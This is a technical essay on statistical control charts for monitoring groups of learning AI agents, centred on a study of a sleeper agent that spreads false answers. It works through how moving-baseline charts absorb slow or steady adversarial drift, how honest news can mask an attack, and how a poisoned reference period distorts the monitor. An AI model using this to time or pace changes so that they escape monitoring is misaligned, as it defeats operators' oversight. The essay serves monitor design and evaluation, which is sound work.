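# Adaptivity and Security in the Statistical Monitoring of Learning Multi-Agent Systems

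## Control charts, learning agents and the two demands on a monitor

Statistical process control means measuring a process repeatedly to detect departures from its usual behaviour. Its main tool is the control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside limits set around a baseline, the mean and standard deviation of earlier measurements. Factories have used control charts for about a century. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies them to groups of AI agents, which are programs that run on language models, keep a memory and act on a user's behalf. These agents learn, so their usual behaviour changes, but a control chart requires a usual behaviour to compare against.

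Suppose a hundred agents answer questions for their users. Some answers stay the same, such as who wrote the Declaration of Independence. Others change, such as today's weather or whether a certain share is up. Only a few agents get each new answer first-hand, and the rest learn it by asking other agents, until most of the group has it. Now one agent begins to give a false answer, at first once in a thousand replies, later once in a hundred, and eventually every second time. The agents that ask it a question store the false answer exactly as they store true ones, and repeat it when others ask them. An outside observer sees the group's answers change in both cases, but the operator wants an alarm only when the false answer spreads, not when agents learn a new true answer.

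Helm and colleagues simulated this setup with a mix of fixed and changing questions and a single sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a set time and then gives adversarial answers with some probability.

### How a Shewhart chart works

The simplest control chart is named after Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to a memorandum of 16 May 1924 in which Shewhart sketched a modern control chart. The principle is to compare what is happening today with what happened before.

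In Phase I, the operator collects calibration data, a run of measurements from a period when the process seems to be working normally. The operator computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, picks a number k, and sets a lower limit at μ − kσ and an upper limit at μ + kσ. For example, if the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 4 and k = 3, the limits are 38 and 62. If some calibration points fall outside the limits, the operator investigates them, may discard them, and computes the limits again. In Phase II, the process runs and the operator checks each new measurement against the final limits. A measurement outside them, such as 63 in this example, raises an alarm.

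When a point outside the limits raises an alarm, the operator by convention assumes that the process is probably out of control and looks for a cause (NIST, *What are Control Charts?*). Calling a process "out of control" here means rejecting the assumption that the new data come from the same population as the calibration data. "In control" means only that the process is statistically predictable, so a group of agents that have all repeated the same falsehood at a steady rate for months can be in control.

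Even a healthy process produces an outlying measurement now and then. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm at a given step when nothing is wrong. A normally distributed measurement has a 0.00135 chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean and the same chance of landing that far below it, so a chart with k = 3 has a false alarm rate of about 0.0027. The run length is the number of steps until the chart raises an alarm. On a healthy process, its average is the reciprocal of the false alarm rate. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates this as 1/0.0027, or one false alarm in about 370 steps. Individual runs vary widely, and if the steps are independent, half of them end within 257 steps. After a fault occurs, the average delay before detection is the reciprocal of the chance of detecting it at each step, so a chart with a 10% chance per step takes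 ten steps on average.

Raising k reduces false alarms but makes faults harder to detect. At k = 2, a healthy process sets off an alarm about once in 22 steps. At k = 5, it does so less than once in a million steps, but the chart reacts only to very large faults. There is no mathematical reason to prefer k = 3. NIST calls the customary false-alarm risk of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" that depends on how much risk the people in charge will accept.

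The figure of 370 also depends on three assumptions that may not hold for agents. The first is that measurements are normally distributed. In an example from NIST, counts that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8 have a 0.009 chance of crossing the upper limit, more than six times the probability for a normal distribution. The second is that the true mean and standard deviation are known, whereas an operator has only estimates. With a baseline of 200 normally distributed measurements, the exact formula in Helm and colleagues gives a false alarm rate of about 0.0031, or one in 320 steps instead of one in 370. With 20 measurements, it would be about one in 115. The third is that successive measurements are independent, but a group of agents with memories carries much of its state from one step to the next. Helm and colleagues assume independence in their theory and concede that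 their simulations do not show it. For a group of agents, 0.0027 is therefore only a nominal rate, and the operator has to find the real one by running the monitor on a system known to be healthy.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

A Shewhart chart tests each measurement alone, so it is slow to detect small changes. A change in the mean of the measurement is called a shift if it is a lasting jump and a drift if it is gradual. Suppose the mean in the example shifts from 50 to 54, a rise of one standard deviation. The upper limit of 62 is still two standard deviations above the new mean, so the chance of an alarm is about 2.3% per step and the average wait is 44 steps. Until the alarm, the plotted points show a visible pattern, with most above the centre line and none outside the limits. NIST warns that points that all fall within the limits do not prove that a process is in control if they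 look non-random.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a threshold. At each step, the operator subtracts the baseline mean and an allowance from the measurement and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. A second total tracks downward deviations in the same way. In the example, with an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 20, ordinary scatter around 50 keeps pulling the total back to zero. After the rise to 54, the total grows by 2 per step on average and reaches the threshold in about ten steps instead of 44. A lasting shift smaller than the allowance adds nothing on average, so the allowance determines which shifts count as negligible.

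An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives older measurements less weight. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959, and Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* says it responds to shifts more quickly because it uses all the data collected so far. Each new average is λ times the latest measurement plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the latest measurement has a weight of 10% and one from ten steps earlier about 3.5%. Averaging reduces ordinary scatter to about 23% of its former size, so the limits can be much closer to the centre line, and the average soon crosses them after a move from 50 to 54.

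Both charts change what the operator compares with the baseline, but they don't determine where the baseline comes from or whether it still applies. A CUSUM with a baseline of 50 will climb the same way after a move to 54, whether the move was honest or dishonest.

### What learning means here, and why one would watch the group

The agents in this problem learn by storing what others tell them and using it again. "Learning" often refers to training, which changes a model's internal parameters, but in the simulations of Helm and colleagues the language model stays the same throughout. Each agent has a database of questions and answers, looks up the most relevant entries before it replies, and adds the answers it gets from other agents. Recent entries count for more.

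Forbidding this could avoid the monitoring problem, but it would make the agents much less useful. When Helm and colleagues gave the agents a memory that did not favour newer answers, accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, the level of chance. The learning that makes the agents useful also spreads the false answer, so an honest agent that stores a lie and repeats it is working as designed.

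One reason to watch the group as a whole is that when a false answer spreads, most of the agents that repeat it are honest, and the change in any one of them may be small and look like ordinary updating. Another reason is scale. Helm and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network on which copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, post, discuss and vote with no direct human involvement. People cannot read everything the agents write, and existing methods for such systems mostly consist of reading samples or reporting averages. A simple before-and-after test does not help much either, because a group that learns nearly always differs between two dates.

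Using a separate chart for every agent raises the overall false alarm rate. With a hundred agents, each on its own chart at k = 3, the chance that at least one chart raises a false alarm at a given step is about 24% if the charts are independent. The operator would have to investigate a false alarm roughly every fourth step, or widen all the limits and lose sensitivity. A single chart for the group keeps the rate at 0.0027, but its alarms do not show which agent caused the change.

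### The two demands

The operator of a group-level chart has to decide whether to update the baseline as the agents learn. A fixed chart estimates the baseline once, from the calibration data. A moving-baseline chart re-estimates it at every step from the last w measurements, so the limits follow the process. Helm and colleagues call the second method "adaptive control". In statistical process control, however, an "adaptive chart" is often one that varies the sample size or sampling frequency depending on the most recent samples, and its baseline may stay fixed.

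Helm and colleagues judge both methods on adaptivity and security. A monitor is adaptive if it "does not raise false alarms at an increased rate" when agents change their answers "in response to genuine environmental change", and secure if it "detects adversarial drift". By their account, the moving-baseline chart is adaptive but not secure, while the fixed chart is secure but not adaptive. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can be both adaptive and secure against every adversary.

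Either demand is trivial to meet alone. A monitor that never raises an alarm is perfectly adaptive, and one that raises an alarm at every step is perfectly secure. Meeting both is difficult, and the second demand, as worded, sets no minimum size for the drift, no deadline for detecting it and no required probability of success. A monitor that detects nine out of ten slow attacks within a month might satisfy an operator and still fail the demand as written.

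How a moving-baseline chart responds to a change depends on how quickly the change happens. A change is slow here if the measurement moves little over w steps compared with its ordinary scatter, and fast if it moves by several standard deviations in far fewer than w steps.

| Origin of the change | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | No alarm. The change passes, as it should. | Alarm, and a false one. |
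| Hostile | No alarm. The chart misses the attack. | Alarm. The chart catches the attack. |

The chart behaves identically within each column. A moving baseline distinguishes changes by their speed, so an operator who relies on it to separate honest from hostile change is assuming that honest change is slow and hostile change is fast. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. A compromised agent that suddenly gives the same strange answer to everyone produces a jump, and ordinary news may spread slowly. But news can also be sudden, as when an election result reaches every agent within a few steps, and a patient adversary can make changes as slowly as ordinary news spreads.

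The upper right cell does not fit the claim that a moving-baseline chart satisfies adaptivity. That claim rests on a simulated run with a 200-step baseline, in which only two questions in ten had changing answers, and those answers changed with a probability of 0.004 per step. The measurement stayed largely within its limits, while a fixed chart on the same kind of system raised repeated false alarms. This is good evidence that the moving-baseline chart can handle slow legitimate change. But the derivation in the same paper shows that after a large enough shift, whoever caused it, the probability of an alarm stays above its usual level for as long as the baseline still contains measurements from before the shift. The chart therefore satisfies adaptivity only when legitimate change is slow relative to the length of its baseline.

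A fixed chart does not identify the source of a change either. It measures how far the group's behavior has moved from the calibration period, so learning by honest agents triggers an alarm once that distance is large enough, however gradual the change.

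## Turning a group of agents into one monitored number

A control chart needs one number per step, but a group of agents produces text. Helm and colleagues ask every agent the same questions at each step and reduce all the answers to a single coordinate. They base their case for and against a moving baseline on charts of that coordinate.

### The simulated group

Helm and colleagues use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in every agent. In the main runs, the answers to two of the ten questions change, each every 250 steps on average. The agents start with different question-answer pairs, and when a true answer changes, the simulator updates only the agents that started with that question.

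At each step, an agent picks another agent at random and asks it five questions. It favours questions it has not asked recently, and each step a question goes unasked makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. With ten questions, an agent returns to each one roughly every second step. The other agent looks up the three most relevant entries in its database and passes them to its language model, with an instruction to return the stored answer, or "I don't know" if no entry matches.

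The relevance of a stored entry is

similarity + e^(−ρ × age)

where similarity compares the stored question with the new one, and age is the number of steps since the agent stored the entry. At ρ = 0.05, the second term is 1 for a fresh entry and falls to one half after 14 steps. At ρ = 0 it is 1 for every entry, so age makes no difference. Helm and colleagues call agents with ρ = 0 static and agents with ρ above 0 dynamic. The two kinds also store answers differently. A dynamic agent stores every substantive answer it gets, while a static agent stores one only if it believes it does not already know the answer.

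Both kinds of agent reached near-perfect accuracy on the fixed questions. On the changing questions, static agents' accuracy fell to 20%, while dynamic agents' accuracy stayed substantially higher but had larger swings, because new information takes time to spread through the group. The comparison changes both the recency term and the storage rule, so it does not separate their effects.

The recency term also has a weakness, because it measures how long ago an agent heard an answer, which may differ from how long ago the answer became true. If an agent has just learned the new answer and then asks a badly informed neighbour, it stores the outdated answer as its newest entry.

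Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a lookup rule in experiments that needed hundreds of runs, because the model was too expensive. Under the rule, an honest agent returns the highest-scoring stored answer to the question. If it retrieves the adversary's answer, it repeats that answer with a probability of at least 0.8, because the real model had done so about 80% of the time. The two versions were almost equally accurate, which supports using the rule for this system, where the model does little except read out a database entry. Agents that weigh what they are told could spread a false answer quite differently.

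The amount of honest change during monitoring is less clear. With two changing questions, each with a probability of 0.004 per step, some answer changes about every 125 steps. In an appendix on larger groups, Helm and colleagues use pools of 50 or 500 questions, a fifth of which change with a probability of 0.04. With 50 questions, an answer changes every two or three steps. The appendix also gives 50 as the number of questions in the main experiments, but the main text gives ten.

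### From answers to a curve

The monitor asks each of the N agents the same M questions, r times each. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then averages each agent's r lists for each question. For agent n at time t, this gives a table X(n,t) with one row per question.

The repetition is needed because an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of unique outputs among repeated answers was as low as 9% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and as high as 100% at temperature 0.7. Helm and colleagues run their agents at temperature 0, which keeps this variation small. An operator whose agents vary their wording more would need more repetitions.

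Next, the monitor computes a distance between every two agent-time pairs:

D(n,t; n′,t′) = ‖X(n,t) − X(n′,t′)‖ / M

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables' entries. The pairs include the same agent at two times, two agents at the same time, and two agents at different times.

The third step turns these distances into a map. The monitor assigns each agent-time pair a point ψ(n,t) in a space of few dimensions, two in the experiments, and chooses the points so that the distances on the map match the measured ones as closely as possible. In symbols, it minimises the sum over all pairs of

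(‖ψ(n,t) − ψ(n′,t′)‖ − D(n,t; n′,t′))²

The technique, multidimensional scaling, is like drawing a map of a country from a table of the distances between its towns. Bridgeford and Helm (2025) introduced this version in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* and called it the temporal data kernel perspective space. They compute the points' positions with a closed-form formula, which reproduces the distances exactly only if those distances fit in the chosen number of dimensions.

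The map still has N points for each time, so the monitor computes Δ(t,t′), a distance between all the agents' points at time t and all their points at time t′. It then applies scaling again, this time to the distances between times. The result is the iso-mirror, a low-dimensional curve in which each point φ(t) represents the state of the whole group at one time. If φ(t) has only one coordinate, the operator can plot it directly on the control chart. Otherwise the operator plots a summary, such as the distance of φ(t) from the origin or from φ(t−1).

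For example, suppose two agents, A and B, answer the same question at three times. The embedding maps the old answer to 0 and the new answer to 1, and A learns the new answer before B.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Distance from previous time | Iso-mirror coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six agent-time pairs are all at distance 0 or 1 from one another, so the map needs only one dimension, and the points match the answers apart from a common shift. The distance between two times is the square root of the agents' summed squared moves. It is 1 between times 1 and 2 and between times 2 and 3, and √2, or about 1.41, between times 1 and 3. These distances form a triangle, so the three times do not fit on a line. Helm and colleagues therefore use Isomap, a variant of scaling that links only near neighbours and measures longer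 distances along the links. The route from time 1 to time 3 through time 2 has length 2, so the three times fit on a line at −1, 0 and 1.

The idea of the mirror comes from research on networks. Athreya, Lubberts and colleagues (2022), in *Euclidean mirrors and dynamics in network time series*, applied it to email traffic among 32,277 Microsoft accounts between January 2019 and December 2020. Their curve was smooth until the spring of 2020, then changed abruptly when people began to work from home. They also proved that, for large networks of a certain kind, the estimated curve is close to the true one. The proof assumes that each member of the network changes independently of the others. Agents that copy one another's answers violate this assumption, so the support for using the iso-mirror on them comes from simulation.

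Collecting the answers takes a lot of computation. Bridgeford and Helm put 100 questions to 99 agents 25 times each, and one round took about three hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. The distance table grows with the square of the number of agents times the number of measurements. For groups of more than 100 agents, Helm and colleagues therefore question a fixed panel of 100, and only at every tenth step. They made sure the panel includes a sleeper agent, which an operator could not do. If 100 out of 100,000 agents are compromised, a random panel of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Otherwise, the monitor would have to detect the false answer in honest agents.

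### What the number leaves out

If B had learned the new answer before A in the example, the last column of the table would be the same, so the iso-mirror does not show which agent changed. Helm and colleagues suggest charting each agent's own path through the perspective space, but this brings back the extra false alarms that come from running many separate charts.

The choice of distance between times also matters. Suppose A holds the new answer and B the old one, and then they swap answers. The distance in the example follows each agent and comes to 1.41. A distance that compares only the overall distribution of points comes to zero, because one agent is still at 0 and the other at 1, so it would miss any reshuffling of opinions that leaves the totals unchanged. But a suitable distance can detect a change in the spread of the agents' answers even when their average stays the same.

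The coordinate also doesn't show why a group moved. Bridgeford and Helm note that their method detects a change in agents' answers but not its source, which could be the language model, the database, a tool or the environment. An operator can narrow down the source by holding some of these fixed or by running a controlled experiment.

The most important gap for security is that the method does not measure whether answers are true. In the example, "new answer" could mean today's correct share price or a lie, and the numbers would be the same. The simulator keeps a list of correct answers, so Helm and colleagues can plot accuracy next to the iso-mirror. An operator who had such a list for every changing question could check the answers directly and would have little need for the chart.

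A change on a narrow subject can also go undetected when most of the questions are about other subjects. Bridgeford and Helm simulated agents that answered 20 questions, and varied how many of the answers changed. When all 20 answers shifted, their test for change in a single agent detected it 93% of the time. When on average only one answer in 20 shifted, by the same amount per question, detection fell to 8%, about the same as the 7% false alarm rate among agents that had not changed. Detection rose back to 92% when the one shift was about 4.5 times as large. Detection depends on the total change over the whole set of questions, and each unaffected question adds noise.

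This makes the simulation of Helm and colleagues a favourable case. The sleeper agent gives the same odd phrase whatever the question, so the attack can affect every row of the table, and the monitor uses the same questions that the agents ask one another. A real operator has to guess which questions will matter, and Bridgeford and Helm concede that there is no principled guidance on when a set of questions is broad enough. The operator also needs permission to question the agents. On a network such as Moltbook, an outside observer may only be able to read the agents' posts.

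### Coordinates for live use

Helm and colleagues computed the perspective space and the iso-mirror from all the times together, after each run had ended. The position of step 500 on their charts therefore depends partly on what the agents did at step 800. If the example is extended with a fourth time, at which both agents adopt a further answer with the value 2, the four coordinates become −1.60, −0.60, 0.40 and 1.81. The coordinate for time 3 moves from 1 to 0.40, although the agents at time 3 have not changed. Athreya and colleagues show that even an ideal mirror is unique only up to rotation and reflection, so a refit could also turn a rising curve into a falling one.

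The published charts thus show what an analyst would see in hindsight. An operator watching the same system live might have had more or fewer alarms, and these experiments do not show which.

Live monitoring requires coordinates that stay fixed. Helm and colleagues describe two ways to get them but test neither. The operator can fit the map once on a reference period and then add each new time point to it. Or the operator can refit the map on a limited stretch of recent data, then rotate, reflect and shift the result to line up with a fixed reference.

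Projection, the usual method for adding a point to an existing map, can hide how unusual the new point is, which is a problem for security. *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* (Trosset, Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two points on a horizontal line, at −1 and 1, and a new point nine units above their midpoint. Projection places the new point on the line at 0, exactly between the other two, and discards the nine units. Similarly, a group that starts to give an answer unlike anything in the reference period could end up in the middle of the map, where it would look ordinary.

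Trosset and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the distances between the old points but lets the line turn. It puts the new point at about 9 or −9, which fit equally well. The chart still shows the novelty, but whether it jumps up or down is a matter of chance. They do not consider either method superior in general, since some users want to ignore such differences. Ignoring them seems unwise for a security monitor. An operator who prefers projection could plot the discarded distance on a second chart, where the example would appear as 9.

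These results concern classical scaling. Isomap needs its own procedure for new points, and the tutorial *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020) describes one that positions a new point according to its similarity to the old ones. Before relying on such a procedure, an operator would have to test how it treats a kind of answer that never occurred in the reference period.

Both ways of fixing the coordinates also depend on a clean reference period. Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary active during that period shapes the coordinates the monitor later uses to judge behaviour. If some agents already repeat a false answer while the operator is fitting the map, a later rise in that answer starts from a position that counts as normal. Moving-baseline charts have this problem as much as fixed ones, because a moving baseline updates the chart's limits but not the underlying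 map.

### Testing two dates, and scoring stability

Bridgeford and Helm built the perspective space for a simpler task, testing whether agents had changed between two given dates. For a single agent, the test measures the distance between its points on the map at the two dates. It then pools the agent's repeated answers from both dates, randomly reassigns them to the dates and recomputes the distance, typically a thousand times. If the agent has not changed, the real distance should be typical of the shuffled distances. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one.

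This test was designed to have a false alarm rate of 5%, but its rate in simulations was 5 to 10%, because shuffling one agent's answers changes the distances used to build the map. Using half the answers to fit the map and the other half to run the test brought the rate back to about 5%. Splitting the answers also lowered the chance of detecting a real change, from 83% to 68% with ten repetitions per question, but only from 97% to 94% with 50.

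A second test, for a whole group, compares the average distance between agents across the two dates with the average distances within each date. It repeatedly swaps the two dates for a random half of the agents to find out what chance alone would produce. This takes much less computation because the map stays the same throughout.

They applied both tests to 99 agents that imitate members of the US Congress, each drawing on the real member's tweets up to each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. The largest changes on public health questions clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, while questions about candy and chocolate showed no such pattern. This is better evidence than a simulation would give that the perspective space picks up real changes in opinion, although these agents learned from people's tweets and never talked to one another.

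However, the agents changed on all three sets of questions, including the one about candy. Bridgeford and Helm call a test of whether anything has changed "zeroth-order" detection. As a next step, they propose measuring a normal rate of change and then looking for departures from it. The control charts of Helm and colleagues follow this proposal. A chart would plot the size of the change since the previous date, as measured by the two-date test, with limits showing how much change is usual.

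*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a different number, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the choice of tools, the rate of agreement between agents, and how often a human has to step in. Rath computes the score over windows of 50 interactions, uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, and declares drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. This is a fixed control chart with only a lower limit. Honest learning also lowers the score, because many of the measures are higher when agents behave as they did at the start.

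Unlike the iso-mirror, the index includes some signs of quality, such as human corrections, and an operator could use its parts to see where to look. But Rath tested it only on simulated workflows, whose parameters also supplied the correct answers, so his figures on how often agents drift are weak evidence about real systems. Another problem is that the rate of human intervention carries only a fifteenth of the total weight. If that rate went from the best possible value to the worst while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall from 1 to 0.93, still far above the alarm threshold.

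## What a moving baseline tolerates and what it absorbs

Once the group's answers have become one number per step, S(t), the operator has to decide which earlier measurements to compare it with. The moving-baseline chart of Helm and colleagues uses the last w of them. Their mean m(t) and variance s(t)² are

m(t) = [S(t−1) + S(t−2) + … + S(t−w)] / w

s(t)² = [(S(t−1) − m(t))² + … + (S(t−w) − m(t))²] / (w − 1)

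The chart raises an alarm when S(t) is more than k·s(t) away from m(t). Each measurement, even one that triggered an alarm, enters the baseline one step after the operator collects it and stays there for w steps.

### Fixed and moving baselines on the simulated agents

In Helm and colleagues' simulation, the moving-baseline chart raised few alarms, while the fixed chart raised repeated false alarms. They had calibrated the fixed chart on steps 100 to 300, after which the iso-mirror coordinate fell below the baseline mean and kept crossing the lower limit. They conclude that a moving baseline is necessary for a reasonable false alarm rate when agents learn.

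That is a strong conclusion to draw from one plotted trajectory, without a count of the alarms on either chart. The 200-step calibration period was also short. One of the answers changed about every 125 steps, so the period contained one or two changes on average, and the fixed baseline covered only a few of the states that a healthy group can be in. The changing questions probably had five possible answers each, since guessing gives an accuracy of 20%, so the group would eventually have returned to earlier states. A fixed chart calibrated over several thousand steps would have had wider limits, fewer false alarms and less sensitivity. On real subjects such as share prices, old answers rarely become true again, so a fixed baseline does go out of date.

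An outdated baseline causes more false alarms the further the group has moved. With k = 3, a legitimate shift of one standard deviation sets off a fixed chart about once in 44 steps, and a shift of three standard deviations sets it off about half the time. Helm and colleagues write that any legitimate shift larger than k standard deviations triggers a false alarm with a probability approaching 1. That overstates the probability for a single step, which is 69% for a shift of 3.5 standard deviations. But the shift lasts, so the probability of at least one alarm within three steps is 97% if the measurements are independent, and the alarms continue until somebody recalibrates the chart.

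### The lag behind a steady drift

Drift is an old subject in process control. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) examined Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts for a process whose mean drifts linearly. On a moving-baseline chart, the baseline also moves but lags behind the process.

Suppose the mean of the measurement rises by b at every step. The measurements in the baseline are between 1 and w steps old, so their average age is (w + 1)/2 steps, and the baseline mean trails the current mean by

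b(w + 1)/2

For now, assume that the operator knows the true standard deviation σ and uses it instead of s(t). The current mean then stays within the limits as long as the lag is smaller than kσ, which means

b < 2kσ/(w + 1)

With w = 200 and k = 3, the right-hand side is about 0.03σ per step. For a process that starts with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, this is a rise of 0.12 per step. After 200 steps the mean has reached 74, far above the fixed chart's upper limit of 62 but still within the moving chart's limits.

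The formula gives the drift speed at which the mean reaches the limit. Measurements scatter around the mean, so at that speed half of them cross the limit, and slower drifts also cause extra alarms. At a quarter of that speed, the alarm probability is about 1.2% per step, more than four times the usual rate. Honest learning therefore causes almost no extra alarms only if it is much slower than 0.03σ per step.

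The formula depends only on k, σ and w, so the chart tolerates hostile drift at the same rate as legitimate drift. An operator who widens the limits to let honest learning pass also lets through hostile drift of the same speed. The limit applies to the sum of the two drifts. If honest learning already moves the measurement up by 0.02σ per step, the chart tolerates another 0.01σ per step of hostile drift upward, or 0.05σ downward.

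Changing the baseline's length does not help to separate them either. A 50-step baseline lags less but tolerates drift of about 0.12σ per step. A 1,000-step baseline tolerates only 0.006σ per step, but takes 1,000 steps to adjust fully to a single honest change.

### Why a lasting shift stops causing alarms

A moving baseline always lags behind a steady drift but eventually catches up with a one-time shift. In Lemma 1 of Helm and colleagues, the mean of a measurement jumps by δ at step t* and stays at the new level. From step t* + w on, the alarm probability is exactly the same as before the jump.

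The proof is short. By step t* + w, the current measurement and all w measurements in the baseline date from after the jump. Each of them equals what it would have been without the jump, plus δ. The baseline mean m(t) therefore also rises by δ, and the difference S(t) − m(t) stays the same. The standard deviation s(t) depends only on differences between measurements and their mean, so it stays the same too. The chart raises an alarm when

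|S(t) − m(t)| / s(t) > k

and the jump has cancelled out of both parts of this ratio. On a fixed chart it would not cancel, because the calibration mean never moves.

The lemma assumes independent measurements, which the simulated agents do not provide. However, its proof works for any process in which the jump adds the same constant to every measurement, even if each measurement depends on earlier ones. A lasting change in scatter would also cancel, since doubling all deviations doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Only a change in the shape of the distribution, such as more frequent extreme values, could permanently affect the alarm rate.

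If an operator has not acted on a shift within w steps, the baseline absorbs it and the chart gives no further reason to act. Helm and colleagues build their theorem about slow adversaries on this lemma. Absorption can also make the chart raise an alarm when the group improves. If the baseline has absorbed a false answer, the agents' return to the true one is itself a jump of size δ.

### The estimated spread grows too

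By Lemma 1, a jump can be detected for at most w steps. A large jump stays outside the chart's limits for a much shorter time, because s(t) grows while the baseline contains both old and new measurements. This follows from the definition of the chart and elementary algebra.

Suppose that j of the w measurements in the baseline come from after the jump, and let p = j/w. The baseline mean has then moved by pδ, so a new measurement exceeds it by (1 − p)δ on average. Mixing two levels that are δ apart adds about p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. Measured in estimated standard deviations, the new level therefore lies

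(1 − p)δ / √(σ² + p(1 − p)δ²)

above the baseline mean. A larger δ increases the numerator and the denominator together, so the result can never exceed √((1 − p)/p). Once p is larger than 1/(1 + k²), this is less than k. A jump of any size is thus reliably outside the limits for only about

w/(1 + k²)

steps. With w = 200, this is 40 steps at k = 2, 20 steps at k = 3 and 8 steps at k = 5.

The table shows how long, in steps, the average measurement stays outside the limits after a jump, with w = 200 and k = 3. The last column uses a different estimate of the spread, explained below.

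| Size of jump | σ known | s(t) re-estimated | Spread from successive differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 50 | 8 | 47 |
| 5σ | 80 | 12 | 76 |
| 10σ | 140 | 18 | 133 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 20 | 170 |

This contradicts Corollary 2 in the appendix of Helm and colleagues, according to which a large enough shift keeps the alarm probability raised until the last old measurement has left the baseline. The proof keeps the estimated standard deviation, s(t), at its old value, which is correct for a chart with a known σ but wrong for the chart they define and simulate. If s(t) is re-estimated, then about 40 steps after a 5σ jump the alarm probability falls below its level on a healthy process, and at step 100 it is below one in a million. Lemma 1 doesn't have this problem because its proof lets s(t) vary.

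A single jump may do little practical damage if the operator responds to the first alarm. A 5σ jump has a 98% chance of raising an alarm at its first step. But if the operator dismisses the first few alarms as noise, the chart will soon look normal.

If a hostile change follows honest news before the baseline has recovered, the wide limits can hide it, even when it is abrupt. Suppose honest news causes a jump of 5σ. A hundred steps later, half of the baseline is old and half is new, and the limits are 2.7 times as far from the centre as usual. The upper limit is 5.6σ above the new level, so a further upward jump smaller than this would probably cause no alarm at its first step. Even a complete return to the old level would stay within the limits.

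Short baselines make the effect extreme. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes the Early Aberration Reporting System, a family of methods for monitoring counts of disease symptoms. One variant, C1, compares each count with the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven counts and raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean. The paper also describes C2, which skips the two most recent counts and uses the seven before them. If the counts jump to a new level and stay there, only the first high count is sure to raise an alarm under C1, because the second is at most 2.27 estimated standard deviations above the mean, however large the outbreak. Under C2, the first three are sure to raise an alarm, because the baseline doesn't include a high count until the fourth.

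### Steady drift at any speed

A similar calculation changes the result for steady drift. Once a drift has lasted for w steps, the measurements in the baseline lie along a slope, which adds b²w(w + 1)/12 to their variance. In estimated standard deviations, the lag is therefore

[b(w + 1)/2] / √(σ² + b²w(w + 1)/12)

As b increases, this approaches a ceiling of about √3, or 1.74 for w = 200. So with k = 3, the mean of a steadily drifting process never reaches the limits, however fast it drifts, and single measurements can cross them only because of scatter.

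Let L be the lag measured in true standard deviations. To raise an alarm, a measurement must exceed its own mean by about k√(1 + L²/3) − L standard deviations. The minimum of this threshold is √(k² − 3), at L = 3/√(k² − 3). For k = 3 the minimum is 2.45, and a normally distributed measurement has a 0.7% chance of exceeding its mean by that much. This is the highest alarm probability that a steady drift can produce, and it occurs when the drift is about 0.012σ per step. For k = 2 the highest probability is 16%, compared with 4.6% for a healthy process, and for k = 5 it is 1.4 in a million, compared with 0.6 in a million.

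| Drift per step | Lag | Alarm probability per step, σ known | Alarm probability per step, s(t) re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.005σ | 0.5σ | 0.65% | 0.45% |
| 0.012σ | 1.2σ | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.03σ | 3.0σ | 51% | 0.13% |
| 0.1σ | 10σ | over 99.9% | practically 0 |

When the process drifts by 0.03σ per step, a chart with a known standard deviation raises an alarm at every second step. A chart that re-estimates the standard deviation raises only half as many alarms as it does on a healthy process.

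The beginning of a fast drift is much easier to detect, because most of the baseline still dates from before the drift. For a drift of 0.1σ per step, the alarm probability peaks at about 32% about 45 steps after the start, and the chart raises about 15 alarms in the first hundred steps. It then stays silent while the drift continues at the same speed. A drift that begins gradually may not cause this burst of alarms.

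These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements and treat m(t) and s(t) as equal to their expected values. In a real baseline, m(t) and s(t) fluctuate, which raises the small probabilities somewhat. Simulating a drifting series of random numbers would be an easy way to check the table, and worth doing before anyone relies on it.

If the figures are right, a moving-baseline chart responds mainly to changes in speed. It does not flag fast learning as long as the learning is steady, which makes it more adaptive than the lag formula suggests, but it also does not flag fast hostile drift that is steady. The figures also suggest that the moving chart in the simulation of Helm and colleagues may have raised no alarm both because its centre followed the group and because its limits widened whenever the group moved. The plotted trajectory alone does not show how much each contributed.

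### Estimating the spread from successive differences

Most of this loss of sensitivity comes from the way the chart estimates the spread, and there is a simple alternative. For independent measurements from a stable process, the squared difference between two neighbouring measurements is 2σ² on average. An operator can therefore estimate the variance by

d(t)² = [sum of the squared differences between neighbours in the baseline] / [2(w − 1)]

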